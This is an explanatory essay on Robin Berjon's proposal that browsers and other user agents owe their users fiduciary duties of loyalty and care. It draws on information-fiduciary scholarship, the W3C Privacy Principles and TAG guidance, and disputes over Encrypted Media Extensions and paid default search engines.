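# Robin Berjon's "The Fiduciary Duties of User Agents", from browsers to AI agents

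## What user agents and fiduciaries are

"The Fiduciary Duties of User Agents" is a paper by Robin Berjon, a technologist who works on web standards. Berjon proposes that web browsers and other software that deals with websites on a person's behalf should owe that person duties like those a lawyer owes a client. The software would have to put the person's interests ahead of those of the company that made it, and Berjon considers a law that would require this.

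Berjon contributed extensively to the technical standards that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) develops for the web, and he founded Web Platform Tests, a shared set of tests for checking that different browsers behave alike. Smashing Magazine also lists him as Vice President of Data Governance at The New York Times, which he left in September 2022. He and Jeffrey Yasskin of Google edit the W3C's statement on privacy, *Privacy Principles* (Berjon and Yasskin, 2025), which refers readers to "The Fiduciary Duties of User Agents" for a longer, informal discussion of the fiduciary idea.

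The paper probably dates from 2021, although Cory Doctorow, a novelist and digital-rights campaigner, called it new in May 2024, in Pluralistic's *The disenshittified internet starts with loyal "user agents"*. It is number 3827421 on SSRN, an online repository that numbers papers roughly in order of arrival. A September 2020 article by the legal scholar Jack Balkin is number 3700087, so Berjon's paper came later. Berjon and Yasskin (2021) already list it among the references in a draft of *Privacy Principles* dated 14 September 2021, and W3C's *Privacy Principles* (2022), an official draft from the following May, also lists it. The paper therefore came before the W3C's finished text on the same duties.

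### What a browser does when it loads a page

When a person types in the address of a newspaper article, the browser connects to the newspaper's server and checks its certificate, a cryptographic credential showing that the server belongs to that address. If the check fails, the browser withholds the page and shows a warning. The person asked for the page, but they also rely on the browser to protect them from impostors. Doctorow, relaying Berjon's point in Pluralistic, sees no real paradox in the refusal. The person can still tell the browser to go ahead if they know better, for example because the site is their own and they forgot to renew its certificate.

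If the check succeeds, the server sends the article with instructions for the browser. Some concern fonts and colours. Others tell the browser to run programs, store a cookie (a small record that the site can read on the next visit) or contact advertising companies' servers. The page may also request the reader's location or permission to send notifications.

The browser does not have to carry out all of this. It runs the page's programs in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with no access to the reader's files, and it asks the reader before revealing their location. It can override the designer's colours, darkening pale grey text for someone with low vision or shifting the colours for someone who is colour-blind. It can also refuse to contact the advertising servers, or contact them without sending the cookies that would let them recognise the reader on other sites.

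The reader and the newspaper both want the article to appear quickly and correctly, but their interests differ over the advertising servers. The newspaper may earn more when advertisers can recognise the reader, while the reader came for the article and may never learn that those servers exist. The essay *user agents*, which criticises how the browser's role has weakened, complains that browsers "can no longer tell us exactly who knows what about us". Much depends on the default settings, which the implementer (the company or project that makes the browser) chose long before the reader arrived. In a later essay, *You're Gonna Need A Bigger Browser*, Berjon argues that browsers heavily favour the sites, because almost all of the intelligence in a browser engine goes into executing the instructions that servers send.

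A user agent is software that stands between a person and the web and acts for the person. The browser is the usual example, and an email program is another. Whether software is a user agent depends on what it does, so a phone app that opens web pages inside itself can be one too. Under the guidance in W3C's *User Agents*, the developer of such an app has to meet a user agent's duties if any part of the app acts as one. These duties don't apply to an app that shows only its own content.

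### Two standards texts that put users first

Engineers had already written down the idea that the web's technology should favour its users. Mark Nottingham wrote *RFC 8890*, "The Internet is for End Users", in 2020 for the Internet Architecture Board, a committee that oversees the design of the internet's standards. Requests for Comments (RFCs) are the documents in which internet engineers publish specifications and advice. *RFC 8890* explains why the board believes that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's core protocols, should favour end users when their interests conflict with those of other parties.

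Nottingham argues that without user agents, a person would have to install a program from every shop, bank and public office they dealt with, and each program would have unrestricted access to their computer. A browser gives all of these organisations limited access instead. He returned to the point in 2026, in *What's Missing in the 'Agentic' Story*, where he calls user agents a form of collective bargaining. In the RFC, he also argues that common standards allow several organisations to build browsers, so people can switch between them fairly easily, which gives implementers a reason to think about what users need. According to Doctorow in Pluralistic, Berjon's paper quotes extensively from the RFC, including the passage on switching.

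That passage relies on incentives, but implementers also have other incentives. A browser may earn most of its money from someone other than its users, even if they can leave. Berjon reports that Apple was receiving at least $18 billion a year, on 2021 figures, for making Google the default search engine in its products. His deliberately high guess is that making Apple's browser, Safari, costs $1 billion a year.

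The W3C's counterpart is a ranking called the priority of constituencies, which goes back at least to design principles from 2007 for HTML, the language of web pages. When different groups' needs conflict, designers of web features are supposed to put users first, followed by people who write web pages, implementers of user agents, writers of specifications and, last, theoretical purity. W3C's *Web Platform Design Principles* (2020) shortens this to "always put user needs above all". In its vision statement, W3C also commits to putting users' needs above those of its members, which include the large browser companies.

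Neither text creates a legal duty, so users have no claim under either if their browser works against them. Both texts guide people who write standards. RFC 8890 is informational, which means it is not on the internet standards track, and its advice is about how the IETF should make decisions. The current version of W3C's *Web Platform Design Principles* is a Group Note, a type of document that neither the W3C nor its members endorse.

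The dispute over Encrypted Media Extensions, a W3C standard for playing copy-protected video in browsers, shows that a rule putting users first does not settle which users' interests should prevail. The W3C finalised the standard in 2017 over the objections of smaller firms, academics and nonprofits representing users. The rule gave the objectors nothing they could enforce. Doctorow, a committed opponent of the standard, argues in Pluralistic that it blocks tools that would adapt a film for colour-blind viewers or remove flashes that can trigger seizures. He attributes the outcome to the W3C's financial dependence on its largest members. Supporters could also appeal to users' interests, since many people want to watch big-budget films at home.

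### What a fiduciary owes

A fiduciary is someone legally bound to put another person's interests first within a relationship of trust. For example, a lawyer who charges by the hour may earn more by continuing a case, but must recommend a settlement offer if the lawyer believes accepting it is best for the client. Erickson (2026) lists surgeons and investment managers as other experts who often owe such a duty. Their clients entrust them with something important and can rarely check their work.

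DeMott explains in *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law* that the common law treats every agency relationship as fiduciary. In an agency relationship, one person acts on behalf of another and under that person's control. For many other relationships, courts decide from the particular facts whether one side owes fiduciary duties to the other. The term "user agent" suggests an agency relationship, but a technical name does not make a browser anyone's agent in law.

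*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) lists four fiduciary duties: loyalty, care, good faith and candour. Loyalty and care matter most for browsers. The duty of loyalty forbids a fiduciary from putting their own interests, or a third party's, ahead of the client's. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes it as a shift in the agent's legal duty "from self-serving to other-serving". The duty of care requires reasonable competence and diligence, including looking into a matter properly before acting.

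A lawyer who prolongs a case to collect more fees is disloyal, even if every filing is flawless. This is self-dealing, which means using a position of trust to benefit oneself at the client's expense. A lawyer who wants the best for the client but negligently misses a deadline breaches the duty of care. Doctorow makes the same distinction for software in Pluralistic, between a "clumsy" user agent, which fails its user through some fault, and a "faithless" one, whose maker designed it to serve somebody else. Better engineering may fix a clumsy agent, but it won't make a faithless one loyal and may make it more effective at serving somebody else.

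Fiduciary duty also requires more than a contract does. Under an ordinary contract, each side may pursue its own interests within the terms. But no engagement letter can list every decision a lawyer will face, and the client could not judge many of those decisions anyway. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) presents fiduciary duty as a legal tool for relationships where the contract is incomplete in this way. When the contract does not cover a decision, the duty requires the lawyer to serve the client's interests.

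Consent is an even weaker safeguard, and privacy law in the United States has relied on it heavily. A company publishes a notice saying how it will use personal data, and once a person clicks to agree, the company is largely free to proceed. Fiduciary law gives clients protections that few people get when they click through a privacy notice. A client can permit a lawyer's conflict of interest, but the lawyer must first disclose the facts that bear on the decision and must still deal fairly afterwards.

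### Information fiduciaries and privacy as trust

Lawyers and doctors owe duties over what people tell them, and legal scholars have long considered extending such duties to companies that hold personal data. Daniel Solove, on his TeachPrivacy blog, credits the late Ian Kerr with the earliest proposal, in 2001, and made a similar one himself in 2004. Jack Balkin developed the best-known version. He argues that people's dependence on digital companies leaves them vulnerable, because the companies use the data they collect to predict and control people's behaviour and to sell others access to those people. He concludes that the law should treat these companies as information fiduciaries, with duties of confidentiality, care and loyalty to their users. The duties would "run with the data", so a company could not escape them by passing the data on.

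A trustee who looks after someone else's money may use it only for that person's benefit, and LPE Project's *When all you have is a fiduciary* finds it "not difficult" to apply the same rule to those who look after information. Platforms need information to do their jobs, and fiduciary law would let them use it only for those jobs. Marks observes in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* that Balkin's proposal shaped academic debate but never took hold in law. Other scholars strongly opposed the proposal, and Tuch aims to answer them in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*.

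Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog, also legal scholars, base their account on trust, which they define as accepting being vulnerable to what someone else does. People can hardly take part in modern life without exposing their finances, messages and habits to companies, so they need assurance that the companies will not exploit that exposure. A duty of loyalty would provide that assurance. It would arise when a company invites trust and controls a person's data and online experience, and the person reveals their vulnerabilities expecting no harm. The company could then not process data or design its products in ways that conflict with that person's best interests.

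Richards and Hartzog distinguish loyalty as obedience from loyalty to a person's best interests. A lawyer must ultimately obey a client who turns down a good settlement, while the trustee of a teenager's inheritance can refuse to buy a sports car and spend the money on education. They prefer the trustee's kind of loyalty for digital services because most consumers have little technical knowledge and even less bargaining power. When a site's certificate fails a browser's check, obedience means letting an insistent user through, whereas loyalty to the user's best interests could mean blocking the page.

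### Where Berjon places the duty

In Pluralistic, Doctorow counts Berjon among the advocates of information fiduciaries. That is broadly fair, although Balkin attaches the duty to the service that holds the data, while Berjon attaches it to the browser, the software that represents the reader in dealing with that service. In the example of the newspaper article, Balkin's version would apply to the newspaper and the advertising companies. Since nobody can sue a piece of software, a legal version of Berjon's duty would have to bind the browser's implementer. *The Web Is For User Agency*, a later essay by Berjon, calls for a legal framework to prevent user agents from abusing the trust that people have to place in them.

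A browser maker that collected no data would owe its users nothing as an information fiduciary, but it could still breach its duties under Berjon's test by shipping a browser whose default settings let every advertiser recognise users from one site to the next.

It also brings the relationship closer to those that fiduciary law already covers. Marks thinks Balkin's proposal failed partly because users never meaningfully delegate anything to digital platforms, and indeed nobody appoints a social network to act for them. A person who opens a browser does give it a task, which is to fetch pages while protecting the person from the sites that serve them. This delegation is weak, since many people use whatever browser came with their device, but it is stronger than any delegation to the platforms in Balkin's proposal.

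Some companies would owe both duties. Google makes the Chrome browser and sells advertising on many of the pages Chrome loads. Balkin's duty would limit what Google does with the data it holds about a reader. Berjon's would apply earlier, to how much of that data Chrome lets Google's advertising business collect.

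## The argument that a browser should be its user's fiduciary

The argument for making a browser its user's fiduciary has four premises: people delegate tasks to software they cannot inspect, the software's developer may have interests opposed to theirs, switching browsers does not solve the problem, and neither does giving consent. This section bases its description of Berjon's argument on Doctorow's detailed account in Pluralistic, not on the paper itself, and draws on Berjon's other writing where it makes the same points.

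Doctorow borrows Berjon's example of encryption to illustrate delegation. People want a private connection without understanding the cryptography, so they let the browser decide whether a connection is safe. Such reliance carries a risk. The privacy lawyer Lindsey Barrett argues in *Confiding in Con Men* (2019) that when clients cannot easily supervise a lawyer or doctor, the expert has an incentive to abuse their trust.

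Most browsers earn their income by selling the default search position, which Berjon blames for a well-known misalignment between their interests and those of their users. Google also collects data through its browser. Doctorow cites research from 2018 which found that an idle Android phone running Chrome sent location data to Google every five minutes.

Nottingham proposed switching as the remedy in RFC 8890, but a person who leaves one browser will usually arrive at another with the same business model. Berjon adds that the defaults on iPhones and Android phones matter more than anything else. Doctorow has more faith in people's ability to leave or to modify their software, but he worries that they are losing it. By his account, more than half of web users have installed an ad blocker, so a site that makes its advertising more invasive risks driving more people to install one. App users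 have no such option, because making a blocker starts with reverse-engineering the app, which in the United States can bring up to five years in prison and a $500,000 fine. The premise about switching is therefore much stronger for apps than for desktop browsers.

Consent fails for a different reason. Asking for it gives people more "privacy labor", the W3C's term in its *Privacy Principles* for the work of checking that others are handling one's data properly. In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022), Richards and Hartzog accuse companies of using behavioural science to "manufacture consent to boilerplate terms that no one reads". In a working note, *Trust in Apps, Docs, and Messages*, Berjon lists W3C workshops from 2014, 2018 and 2022 that were each supposed to fix how browsers ask for permission.

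Doctorow concludes that a faithful user agent must be a fiduciary. For instance, it would block tracking automatically, which most email programs do not do.

The premises show that people need protection, but not that the protection has to be a fiduciary duty. A legislature could instead ban particular practices, such as tracking people from site to site. A general duty of loyalty is vague, but it also covers practices nobody has thought of yet. Doctorow says it would help separate good innovation from bad, since he considers new ways of thwarting a user's will always bad.

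A legal duty would fall on the implementer, but the responsible company is harder to identify when one company makes the software and another, the deployer, provides it to users. For example, a phone app may open web pages with a component from the phone's manufacturer. Marks, writing about AI systems, would hold the deployer responsible. Under that approach, the app's developer would answer for any tracking it added.

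### Faults and disloyal designs

The difference between a clumsy user agent and a faithless one matters most outside the browser, where Doctorow believes faithlessness is now normal. He says voice assistants send requests through the manufacturer's servers, and the manufacturer uses the requests to profile the speaker. The assistants also record people who are not talking to them and pass the recordings to subcontractors. Some apps try to detect whether a person is hiding their location with a virtual private network (VPN) and report their guess to the app's maker. Phones give their owners a persistent tracking number and transmit it without permission. Apple now asks first, but Doctorow complains that it offers no way to opt out of its own tracking.

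Some of these examples are less clear than he suggests. A voice assistant may need a remote server to recognise speech, and a recording that starts when nobody has addressed the device could be a malfunction. Using the recording to build a profile is harder to excuse. Outsiders would also find it difficult to tell whether a company chose a harmful default or overlooked it.

The W3C's definition of disloyalty depends little on intent. Processing is disloyal if it harms the user's interests and benefits someone else, even if it happens alongside something the user wants. A manufacturer that exploited a recording would be disloyal under this definition even if the recording was accidental.

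### The expired certificate

A browser that blocks a page because its certificate has expired can't detect that the site's owner merely forgot to renew it. If the user is that owner, letting them override the warning produces a better result, because they know why the certificate expired. Loyalty to the user can therefore require a browser to block a page at first and load it once the user insists.

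Companies can use the same reasoning to defend refusals that serve themselves. Doctorow gives the example of Unfollow Everything, a tool by Louis Barclay that clicked through Facebook's settings pages to unfollow every account for a user. Facebook shut it down with legal threats and said it was protecting its users. The comparison with the certificate warning is weak because a browser maker gains nothing from keeping a page closed, and its users can override the warning. Facebook benefits when people keep scrolling through posts from accounts they follow, and its users could not overrule the decision.

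### Whether users may always override

Doctorow thinks a loyal agent should interrupt a user who is about to come to harm, explain the danger, and then let the user go ahead. He accepts security specialists' main objection, that a scammer can talk a victim through any override. Banks face the same problem with large withdrawals. But he argues that beyond a certain point, extra checks mostly obstruct honest customers, who rarely encounter them, while fraudsters practise getting past them every day. He also expects any company that can overrule its users to do so for its own benefit.

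The W3C agrees with him about certificates. Under its *Privacy Principles*, a user agent makes it difficult but not impossible to connect to a site that it cannot verify. The rule is stricter for permanent monitoring of a person's behaviour, where the user agent is expected to prevent the person from consenting at all. Berjon, who edits *Privacy Principles* with Yasskin, defends the general idea in *The Web Is For User Agency*, writing that giving people greater agency "sometimes means making decisions for them".

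These two cases differ in who benefits from the override. A site's owner benefits from dismissing its certificate warning, but permission for permanent monitoring mainly benefits the company that asks for it. If browsers let users grant that permission, any site could demand it as a condition of entry, so users are in a stronger position to refuse when their browser won't let them agree.

One of Doctorow's own examples supports this reasoning. More than twenty years ago, he and Seth Schoen saw Microsoft demonstrate a system that would let remote servers demand an accurate report of the software on a person's computer. A website could use the report to turn away anyone with an ad blocker. Schoen proposed a hardware switch that would let owners falsify the report. Doctorow presents the switch as a way for owners to keep control, but it would also have made the reports less useful to whoever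 demanded them. The W3C's ban on consenting to permanent monitoring would similarly leave sites little to gain by asking for that consent.

Monitoring can also affect people who never agreed to it. Doctorow mentions that his parents gave their genetic data to the testing company 23andMe, so the company has his too. Allowing users to override every protection is harder to justify when doing so can also harm other people.

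The W3C's rule is therefore better for permanent monitoring, while Doctorow's suits decisions that mainly affect the user. But the W3C's rule still lets implementers decide what counts as permanent monitoring, and Doctorow does not trust them with that kind of power. For ordinary permissions, under milder guidance from the W3C's Technical Architecture Group (TAG), users can grant a page more access, and the user agent should help them notice when they may be giving away more than they intended.

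### The legal route

Doctorow reports that Berjon has in mind a fiduciary duty imposed by law and cites Barrett's article. Barrett writes about the United States, where privacy statutes cover particular sectors, such as children's data. Companies that fall outside these statutes can largely do what they like with personal data, as long as they avoid the unfair or deceptive practices that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices. Under fiduciary duties, companies would instead owe obligations to their users unless the law provided otherwise. Barrett also thinks courts could apply the duties to manipulation and discrimination, which privacy law often doesn't cover.

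Barrett insists that the duties must be compulsory. Balkin and his fellow legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain had suggested letting companies opt in, in exchange for exemption from state privacy laws. She replies that a scheme weak enough to attract companies would achieve little, and that companies would have no reason to join a strong one.

Berjon also applies the idea to Europe. According to Doctorow, he presents a fiduciary duty as a remedy for the failure to enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which Doctorow calls "solidly written, and dismally enforced". Barrett's article does not support this claim. Writing in 2019, when regulators were only beginning to apply the GDPR, she praised its enforcement system, which gives people a right to go to court, allows collective actions and obliges regulators to hear individual complaints.

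A new duty would not help much if the same regulators had to enforce it with the same resources. Placing it on browsers could help because regulators cannot inspect every website, but they could oversee the few companies that make the browsers most people use. A change to a browser's default settings also affects every site its users visit. A specific rule about browser defaults would have the same advantages, since they come from regulating browsers, not from the fiduciary duty itself.

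### Shareholders and business models

The best-known critics of information fiduciaries are Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and the law professor David Pozen. Their paper *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) criticizes Balkin's proposal for companies that hold data, but most of their objections would also apply to a company that makes a browser. Khan and Pozen argue that fiduciary duties to users conflict with corporate law. Most large American technology companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors owe fiduciary duties to shareholders. If a company also had to put its users first, its directors might have to breach those duties to comply.

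Tuch replies that the duties bind different parties. The company would owe loyalty to its users, while its directors would continue to owe theirs under Delaware law. Directors must pursue profit within the law, even if they believe that having the company break it would benefit shareholders. Investment firms such as BlackRock already owe fiduciary duties to the investors they advise while having shareholders of their own. Tuch's reply is convincing for a duty imposed by law. It is weaker for one that a browser maker adopts voluntarily, because the directors could not then point to a legal obligation. This is another reason to prefer Barrett's compulsory version.

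Khan and Pozen also doubt that a company can be loyal to people while making money from their data. They imagine a doctor, Marta Zuckerberg, who earns her income by helping companies market goods to her patients. Barrett answers that real doctors have such conflicts, and points to the drug company Purdue Pharma, whose sales tactics influenced what doctors prescribed and helped create the opioid crisis. Her example shows that fiduciary duties can exist alongside serious conflicts of interest, but also that they can fail to prevent the resulting harm.

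Her better answer is that a fiduciary duty would prohibit a business from exploiting its users, so a business that depends on exploitation would have to earn money in another way. For example, a search engine can match advertisements to the search instead of the person. Tuch likewise argues that a strong temptation to exploit people is a reason to impose fiduciary duties, and notes that Khan and Pozen themselves want these companies to change. But he concedes in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* that the objection shows a need to specify how far the duties extend and how strict they are.

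Neither reply deals with market power. Khan and Pozen fear that the fiduciary idea encourages complacency about the dominance of a few companies and distracts from stronger regulation. A duty of loyalty would not reduce Chrome's market share or make it easier for a new browser to compete. Tuch does not claim otherwise and wants only to keep the idea available alongside structural reforms.

### Where fiduciary law fits

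James Grimmelmann, the law professor who wrote the LPE Project essay on information fiduciaries, thinks fiduciary law fits platforms' handling of data well but is harder to apply to their recommendations. Platforms have a financial interest in almost everything they recommend. Spotify, for example, has different licensing deals with different music companies. A ban on every conflict would stop platforms from giving most of the advice people want from them, while a rule that allowed conflicts after a vague disclosure would make loyalty meaningless. For search engines, the best test he could devise was whether the company returned the results it believed users would find most relevant, which would be difficult for a court to establish.

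Berjon also thinks fiduciary law fails when a platform serves people whose interests conflict. eBay cannot be loyal to both the buyer and the seller in the same sale, and YouTube cannot be loyal to both a video's creator and viewers who do not want to see it.

A browser mostly avoids this last problem because it only has to represent the reader in dealing with the site. That makes Berjon's version of the duty easier to apply than Balkin's. The problem returns when the company that makes the browser also works for the other side, as Google does when it sells advertising on the pages that Chrome loads. Browsers that suggest articles or choose a search engine are also making recommendations, and Grimmelmann's doubts apply fully to those.

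Marks offers a more general test. He argues that fiduciary law has always required a defined purpose, meaningful delegation by the user, and vulnerability that comes from trust, and that digital platforms lack all three. A social network has no single purpose, because people use it to follow friends, read news, sell furniture and pass the time. They delegate nothing to it. They do reveal a lot about themselves, which Balkin and Barrett would say makes them vulnerable, but Marks thinks this vulnerability doesn't come from trust in the way fiduciary law requires.

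A browser meets each condition better. Its purpose is fairly definite, and users delegate to it, at least weakly, when they ask it for a page. They are also vulnerable to it, because it handles their passwords and can access every page they visit.

It is less certain that users trust their browsers. Berjon's paper quotes the writer Maria Farrell on phones: "We love our phones, but we do not trust them." People can rely on software because they have little choice, and a court might not treat such reliance as trust. Marks would look at how a company markets and designs its product and how people use it. Under that approach, a company that advertises privacy, as Apple does for the iPhone, would be easier to hold to a duty of loyalty than one that promises nothing. A statute could avoid this uneven result by imposing the duty on every browser maker.

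### What developers and users expect from such a law

The first empirical study of a data fiduciary law supports Tuch's concession that the duties need specifying. In *Evaluating a Data Fiduciary Standard for Privacy*, Tang, Bayer and colleagues (2025) presented nine US mobile app developers with a hypothetical law that would oblige anyone collecting data to act in users' best interests and put their well-being first. In interviews of about half an hour, each developer went through the published privacy label of an app they had worked on and judged whether each listed practice met the standard. The researchers then asked 390 American users to rate 26 of these practices on a five-point scale.

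Eight of the nine developers and 89.7% of the users supported the law, but they expected different things from it. Three developers said they would change nothing about their apps, and five expected only minor changes. The ninth, the only one to oppose the law, expected substantial changes. One of the three who would change nothing worked on a finance app and had cited fraud prevention as a reason to collect users' sexual orientation. Another developer said complying would include connecting users with more sales and promotions.

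Users and developers disagreed most about passing data to other companies.

| Practices rated | Developer's judgement | Most users said it was in their interest | No clear majority | Most users said it was not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 collecting data | In users' interest | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| 5 collecting data | Not in users' interest | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 sharing data | In users' interest | 0 | 1 | 3 |
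| 2 sharing data | Not in users' interest | 0 | 0 | 2 |

In one case, a developer thought it was in users' interest to send their email addresses to other companies so that a shopping app could show them recommended content, but 83.8% of users disagreed.

Nine interviews cannot represent developers in general, and the study was about apps, not browsers. Its results still bear on Berjon's proposal because a browser maker would also judge its own conduct, at least until someone challenged it. Tang and colleagues suspect that the law was popular because it was vague enough for people on both sides to see what they wanted in it. They warn that large companies would interpret the standard to suit themselves while courts and regulators were still working out its meaning, and conclude that an effective law would need concrete guidance on what it requires.

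## What the duties require in web standards

Two W3C documents set out duties that a user agent owes its user. *Privacy Principles* lists four: protection, discretion, honesty and loyalty. It became a W3C Statement in May 2025, meaning that the W3C and its members endorsed it after extensive consensus-building. The TAG's *User Agents*, dated 22 October 2026, keeps protection, honesty and loyalty and applies them to more than privacy. It is a Group Note and lacks that endorsement.

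### How much came from Berjon's paper

Berjon's paper became less prominent as *Privacy Principles* developed. In the September 2021 draft, W3C's task force called the relationship between user and browser "fiduciary agency" and cited the paper for the idea that a browser may protect users from their own decisions. By May 2022 the editors had changed the phrase to "trustworthy agent". They used "fiduciary" only to report that academics often describe the relationship this way, citing only Berjon's paper. They added that the word has a distinct legal meaning in some countries, which may be why they avoided it. In the September 2023 draft and the 2025 Statement, W3C cited legal scholarship first and offered Berjon's paper as "a longer informal discussion".

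The four duties come from Richards and Hartzog's article *Taking Trust Seriously in Privacy Law*, which every draft since 2021 has credited. Berjon's contribution was to apply such duties to the browser. He also co-edited every draft, so the drafts' citations of his paper are weak evidence that it persuaded anyone else.

The link to the note by W3C's TAG is more distant. The TAG thanks *Privacy Principles* for "the initial version of these duties" and does not cite Berjon. It cites Nottingham's RFC 8890 for the rule that a user agent serves its user. The idea is older than Berjon's or Nottingham's work. In *The Case for User Agent Extremism*, Dash (2013) had already found social and even political implications in the term "user agent".

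### Protection and honesty

In *Privacy Principles*, W3C expects a user agent to protect a user's data by encrypting it, limiting how long it keeps it, helping ensure that others collect only what is strictly necessary, and requiring guarantees from anyone it can reasonably know is receiving the data. The TAG's version of protection starts with security. Opening a page should be safe, so the page must not be able to install software or access hardware merely because someone visited it. The data that sites receive should match the user's preferences and be kept to a minimum.

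Suppose a newspaper and a shoe shop both include a frame from the same advertising company on their websites. If the browser sends that company the same identifying cookie from both sites, the company learns that one person visited both. The TAG counts this as a breach of protection because browsers can feasibly avoid it. Both visits also reveal the person's IP address, which identifies their internet connection, but the TAG doesn't count this as a breach because revealing a stable address is "currently unavoidable".

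Because of the word "currently", a disclosure that is acceptable today could become a breach once browsers have a practical way to prevent it. Like a lawyer's duty of care, the duty of protection does not guarantee success. A browser with an undiscovered security flaw can still meet the duty if its maker isolates the browser's components and employs people to find and fix vulnerabilities.

Honesty requires a user agent to give its user relevant information that it can reasonably be aware of and that increases the user's autonomy. The user must be able to understand the information, and it must come at a suitable moment, which W3C thinks is almost never while someone is trying to read a page. Neither a long legal notice nor a very short summary in a consent dialog satisfies the duty. After a user consents to some use of their data, the browser should keep them informed about that use, more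 prominently if the likely effects are greater.

In one of the TAG's examples, a browser breaches the duty of honesty by persuading people to give it their account information and then quietly using that information to target advertising. A browser can meet the duty without interrupting the user by showing an icon in the address bar while a site records sound.

### Loyalty and discretion

The definition of loyalty has changed since 2021. In its first draft, W3C's task force defined self-dealing as a user agent processing data for someone else's benefit and not directly in the user's interest. Since 2023, the processing must also be detrimental to the user to count as disloyal. A crash report that helps the browser's developers and doesn't harm the user was self-dealing under the old wording, but is not automatically disloyal under the new one. The implementer still has to justify it, because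 W3C adds that any processing not explicitly in a user's interest "is likely to be disloyal". W3C's reason is that extra processing almost always adds risk.

The TAG's rule covers everything a user agent does, not only its handling of data. It puts the user's interests before those of the implementer and everyone else. A browser may charge for its services, but it breaches the duty if it stops people from taking their saved passwords to a competitor. *The Browser Is The User's Agent. But Who Is The User?* on shkspr.mobi, by a writer with fifteen years in the mobile phone industry, gives older examples of disloyalty. Windows Phone 7's browser would not download MP3 files without copy protection. Some Symbian phones would not send an MP3 by Bluetooth, because the phone company wanted to protect its income from ringtones.

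The duty of discretion requires a user agent to make its best efforts to disclose the personal data it manages carefully, but not to keep that data secret. A browser that fills in someone's address when they order shoes is sharing personal data discreetly. It would breach the duty if it also put their date of birth into a hidden field on the same form.

The TAG dropped discretion before publishing its first draft, *Web User Agents* (Capadisli, 2025), in November 2025, and the final note does not explain why. Much of discretion now falls under protection, which covers data the browser reveals "to sites or other observers". But that wording does not clearly cover what implementers do with data they already hold, such as a browsing history they synchronise between a person's devices. The note also omits the limits on keeping data and the guarantees from recipients that *Privacy Principles* requires.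 *Privacy Principles* still applies and has the W3C's endorsement, so discretion remains part of the W3C's guidance.

### When an app becomes a browser

The TAG considers any product that can load arbitrary pages from the public web to be a user agent. A social network's app does this when someone taps a link and a newspaper article opens inside the app. The app's developer can display the article with a component such as Apple's SFSafariViewController or Android Custom Tabs, which takes on the duties and clearly separates outside pages from the app's own content. A developer who instead uses a WebView, a more basic component that does not implement the duties, must fulfil them in the app itself. If the app recorded what people tapped in the article and used this to target advertising, the developer would probably breach the duty of loyalty. Doctorow claims in Pluralistic that in-app browsers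 are designed to thwart people's wishes about tracking.

The duties extend to the social network's own posts only if the app does not distinguish clearly enough between its own content and outside pages, for example by showing no address bar or other sign of where a page comes from. In 2023 Berjon observed that people increasingly failed to see the browser as separate from the social network, which supports the TAG's rule. Without a clear distinction, users cannot know when the software is supposed to work for them.

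The rule is more likely to change how apps display outside pages than how they choose posts. It could require a social network to put users ahead of the company across its whole feed, which is close to what Balkin wanted from platforms, but the network could avoid this by adding an address bar.

### Copy protection as a bargain

A browser with Encrypted Media Extensions (EME) plays a protected film but does not help its user copy it. In Pluralistic, Doctorow calls EME "the treacherous user agent in your browser". The TAG considers it an imperfect compromise that browser makers made on their users' behalf.

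According to the TAG, browser makers and the W3C began to worry in about 2012 that copyright owners would allow their films only on platforms outside the web. Viewers could promise not to copy a film, but nothing would hold them to it. EME makes the promise credible because a person who plays the film automatically accepts the restriction on copying. The TAG considers such a commitment loyal if it restricts only the use of the service the person wanted, and if the person can abandon the service and clear their data without further consequences.

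The TAG acknowledges that many people think EME was a mistake, but argues that a user agent that bargains badly has breached its duty of loyalty only "if it wasn't putting its users first". This test is more lenient than the one in *Privacy Principles*, under which a potential conflict with the user's interests can be enough. It is also hard to apply, since outsiders know little about why companies accepted the bargain. The companies also had a conflict of interest. According to shkspr.mobi, most browsers come from companies that make a lot of money selling audio and video.

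EME may also affect people who never play a protected film. Doctorow says nobody can now release a full-featured browser without permission and a paid licence from one of a few dominant companies. If he is right, EME reduces everyone's choice of browser, and the bargain fails the TAG's condition that a commitment should restrict only the service a person chose. This objection is stronger than the complaint about copying, because viewers can avoid that problem by not watching.

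The TAG is more demanding about extensions to EME. Yasskin (2025), writing for the group in May, asked that any new capability bring users something valuable in return, though he took no position on whether the original bargain was justified. The capability should bring to the web a clear body of content that would otherwise stay off it, and that content should be worth the disadvantages. If the capability would only be more convenient for copyright owners, they could offer users something else in return. These conditions are easier to check than the companies' motives.

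Work on EME continues, and the minutes of a W3C Media Working Group meeting in May record a concern about preserving its "delicate balance" (W3C, 2026). In October the TAG extended the duty of loyalty to negotiations of this kind. Under that duty, companies that provide user agents should take reasonable steps to learn and represent the interests of different users, and should not treat themselves as users' only representatives. That would give more weight to the needs of the colour-blind viewers Doctorow mentions, which may differ from those of most viewers.

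### Paying for the default search engine

Google's payments to Apple to be Safari's default search engine create a different problem, because the money comes from neither the user nor the implementer. In 2023, Berjon roughly estimated how much browsers earned from such arrangements. Apple received $18 billion, and after subtracting his guess at the cost of making Safari, he calculated a profit margin of 94%. Google doesn't have to pay for the default in Chrome, so he estimated what it was worth to Google. Chrome had roughly three times Safari's market share, which suggested $54 billion. He reduced this to $30 billion because Apple's customers are richer and Google has other reasons to pay Apple, then subtracted $2 billion in costs to get $28 billion.

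Together, the two browsers produced about $45 billion a year that went to other products and to shareholders. This total relies on Berjon's guesses from old figures, and the Chrome figure is especially uncertain. The legal position has since changed. In September 2025, Judge Amit Mehta, who was hearing the US government's antitrust case against Google, barred exclusive deals for default search but let Google continue paying for placement.

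The TAG changed its position on payment in 2026. The August draft, *Web User Agents* (Capadisli, 2026), allowed a user agent to collect payment "as long as that payment is fair and was agreed ahead of time". The draft did not mention payments from third parties. If the condition covered those payments too, most default-search deals would have been doubtful, since few people agree to a deal such as the one between Apple and Google before they buy a phone.

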